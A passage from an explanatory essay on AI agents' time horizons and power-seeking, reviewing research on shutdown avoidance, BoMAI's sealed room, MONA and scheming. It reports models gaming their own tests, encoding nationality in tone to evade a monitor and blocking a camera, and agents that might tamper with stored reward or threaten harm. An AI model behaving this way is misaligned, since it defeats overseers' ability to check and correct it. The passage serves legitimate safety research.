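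Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They take a reward function, shuffle which states receive which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions make a given action optimal. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything available after another action, the first action is optimal in at least as many versions as the second. This result holds for every discount factor from 0 to 1, but it requires exact symmetries that are hard to find in practice.

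Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown applies to more environments, but only to agents that maximise long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. These agents tend to avoid states they can never leave, and researchers often model shutdown as such a state. For γ close to 1, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They caution that all their results concern optimal policies in finite problems, and that trained policies are rarely optimal.

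A result that holds at every discount factor is compatible with the payoff condition because the two measure different things. In one of the paper's examples, rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3 at every discount factor, and shutdown has a power of 1/2. The definition of power multiplies future reward by (1−γ)/γ, which cancels the effect of the horizon. Without that factor, the advantage over shutdown is γ/(6(1−γ)), the payoff condition's upper limit with g = 1/6. This advantage is 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. A short-sighted agent may prefer to stay on for just as many reward functions, but it would give up much less reward to do so.

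Another result in the same paper limits what an operator can achieve with the discount factor alone. For any reward function and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues construct a second reward function that has the same optimal policies at one factor as the original has at the other. The new rewards credit the agent immediately for the future value of the state it is in. If a designer tried to speed up learning by rewarding a robot as soon as it reached states from which it could later deliver more parcels, the robot would disable the meter at γ = 0.9.

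Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using such theorems to predict what real agents will do. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat Dreamland much like shutdown, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. He also points out that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it by every available means. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Such values add to K in the payoff condition, and the theorems don't determine by how much.

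### A sealed room

If the incentive to get around restrictions grows with the horizon, designers could try to build agents that value only the near future. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It maximises only the total reward of the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for any remaining steps.

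BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode ends. By then all of the agent's rewards are fixed, so power over the outside world can't raise them. In terms of the payoff condition, n is zero for any gain outside the room. The room matters as much as the short horizon, because an agent with 100-step episodes and access to the outside world could still benefit from circumvention for most of each episode. BoMAI's episodes could in principle be long without putting the outside world at risk, because no outside gain can arrive before they end. Inside the room, the agent still has an incentive to influence the operator.

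The agent also has to believe all this, and it learns its model of the world from experience. Cohen and colleagues worry about a model in which reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator typed. Such a model can fit all past experience if nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that used it might persuade the operator to leave the room and start a process that later changes the stored reward.

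Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to penalise models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens within an episode. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model that tracks the outside world during an episode needs more memory than one that tracks only the room. Under this assumption, the probability that their agent, BoMAI, eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. They also prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the human mentor it learns from. These results concern the limit of endless learning, and no real computer could run the algorithm. For the agent's behaviour before that limit, they offer only an informal argument that it would learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door is open.

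### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that works with existing language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high reward at any later step. Under MONA, the program trains each action only on

r^I + r^A,

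where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, such as disabling a meter and then crossing freely. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, its objective gives it no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent does have an incentive to make the overseer approve of its current action, so the method doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step.

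The MONA paper compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first two, the model was Gemini 1.5 Flash and each episode had two steps.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten test cases and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write very simple tests that its code could easily pass. The resulting model earned high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues repeated each method with ten random seeds. At the start, they told the model it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.

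In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. Cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances in a more negative tone for some nationalities and used the tone to decide. Penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality. These results held across five seeds.

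The third environment was a small grid in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in. Without discounting, this gives a higher total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box, as intended. The agent became more likely to block the camera as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the span over which it optimised. When they added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer span to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there were some spans at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

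The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, which was then used as the approval for the rewritten application. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the text. The approval had given the agent the later reward at the first step, much as Turner and colleagues' constructed rewards make a short-sighted agent act like one with a long horizon.

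These are small tests of a method meant for much more capable systems. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction task in which they expected ordinary training to make two agents collude. It didn't do so reliably, so they couldn't use the task to test whether MONA helps. They also show that looking further ahead doesn't always increase total reward. In one constructed problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

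### Goals that outlast the episode

The payoff condition is exact for an agent that maximises a discounted sum and knows K and g. It also holds for programs that leave out the outer discount factor, since it depends only on the inner one. Constrained Markov decision processes can also represent circumvention, with an added state in which the meter is disabled.

The discount factor and the episode length determine which behaviour training reinforces, but the resulting agent may have goals with a different horizon. An agent trained at γ = 0.9 therefore may not treat a restriction as the formula predicts for γ = 0.9.

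Suppose two robots train in 20-step episodes with γ = 0.9. One values only the current episode, while the other values all the parcels it will ever deliver. If the second robot disables the meter at the first step, it loses 20 and gains less than 8 in discounted reward, so training makes this behaviour less likely. But if neither robot can reach the meter during training, both behave the same way and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one. In a later job of 1,000 steps with a meter in reach, the second robot would gain a net 979 by disabling it at the first step.

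The second robot might also leave the meter alone during training because it expects that the program would otherwise correct it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. He argues that if this is a good strategy for gaining power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate it. Scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the episode, and he considers both goals that arise independently of any plan to do well in training and goals that depend on such a plan. He also distinguishes the period over which training actually gives a model incentives from the unit people would intuitively call an episode. The two can differ if, for example, a designer thinks of each conversation as an episode but the program passes credit from one conversation to the next.

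Carlsmith discusses using adversarial training to counter such goals. For the two robots, this would mean putting a meter within reach during training and penalising the robot that disables it. This works only if the second robot tries to disable the meter during training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on their own method. It removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, but it can't guarantee that a model won't pursue multi-step hacks. For example, if developers give a model a stable "character", that character may pursue such hacks even though training never rewarded them.

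Learned goals have differed from the training objective in small examples. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He argues that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that models trained on a wide range of human text are less likely to make this kind of mistake. This is a reason to doubt that learned goals will differ greatly from the training objective, but it is less convincing about horizon, because a model that understands its task perfectly could still value outcomes after the episode, and human text is full of long-term goals.

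The training program has some influence over the learned horizon. Pardo and colleagues' Hopper agents learned either to dive or to keep hopping, depending on how the program treated the time limit. But those agents had no wider goals that could conflict with the setting, so we can't infer from them what happens in a model that brings goals from earlier training.

### Harm that a short-sighted agent ignores

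An agent that doesn't value the future has no reason to seek power over it or to protect it. Cohen and colleagues consider a case where BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Once it received the reward, it would have no incentive to call off the threat. They reply that the operator could make any such threat harmless by doing nothing after leaving the room, since the agent can act outside only through the operator.

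This reply doesn't cover advice that the operator wants to follow. If a plan looks good to the operator in the room but causes harm a year later, BoMAI loses no reward by recommending it. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only so far as the operator can tell the difference. They consider this a failure that people can correct by trial and error. For example, a team could use one episode to ask for a proposal and the next to ask for the best argument against it. Trial and error is safe only if the first mistake is small enough to recover from.

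MONA brings future consequences back into the objective through the overseer's evaluations. In the market example, an overseer who knows about the stallholders can mark down a shortcut at step 95 as much as one at step 5, even though the complaint arrives after the episode. That would remove the late cluster of shortcuts without giving the robot a reason to disable anything. But this works only if the overseer anticipates the harm. If nobody expects complaints, a MONA robot that gains 1 immediately from each shortcut will take it at every step, whereas an ordinary robot in a 100-step episode would learn from the complaints and take it only ten times. None of the three MONA environments includes delayed harm that the overseer failed to foresee, so the experiments don't measure this drawback.

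### Work that needs a long horizon

Limiting an agent's horizon is easiest when it doesn't need to plan ahead, but developers increasingly want agents that do. OpenAI has trained a model for long-running work. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, every turn gets credit from a single final score, which is the kind of long-range credit that MONA removes.

In reply, Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent can do long tasks without long-range optimisation if the overseer's approval is good enough. If approval equals the true future value of each action under the best policy, the MONA agent also follows a best policy. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. These results require approval that is exactly right in every state, which no overseer of a long software project can provide.

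MONA gives up effective strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on those players' approval would probably not have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expected MONA to become useful once people could no longer detect and correct it.

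A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole run, letting the agent optimise over the next M steps and using approval for everything after that. Rewards beyond M then have no direct influence, whereas discounting only makes their influence fade. For the robot with K = 20 and g = 1, any M of 20 or less removes the gain from disabling the meter, provided the overseer doesn't approve of it. But a step can be anything from one web request to a long stretch of autonomous work. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. An agent that can do more in a single step therefore needs shorter steps, so the overseer has to judge more of them in a long task.
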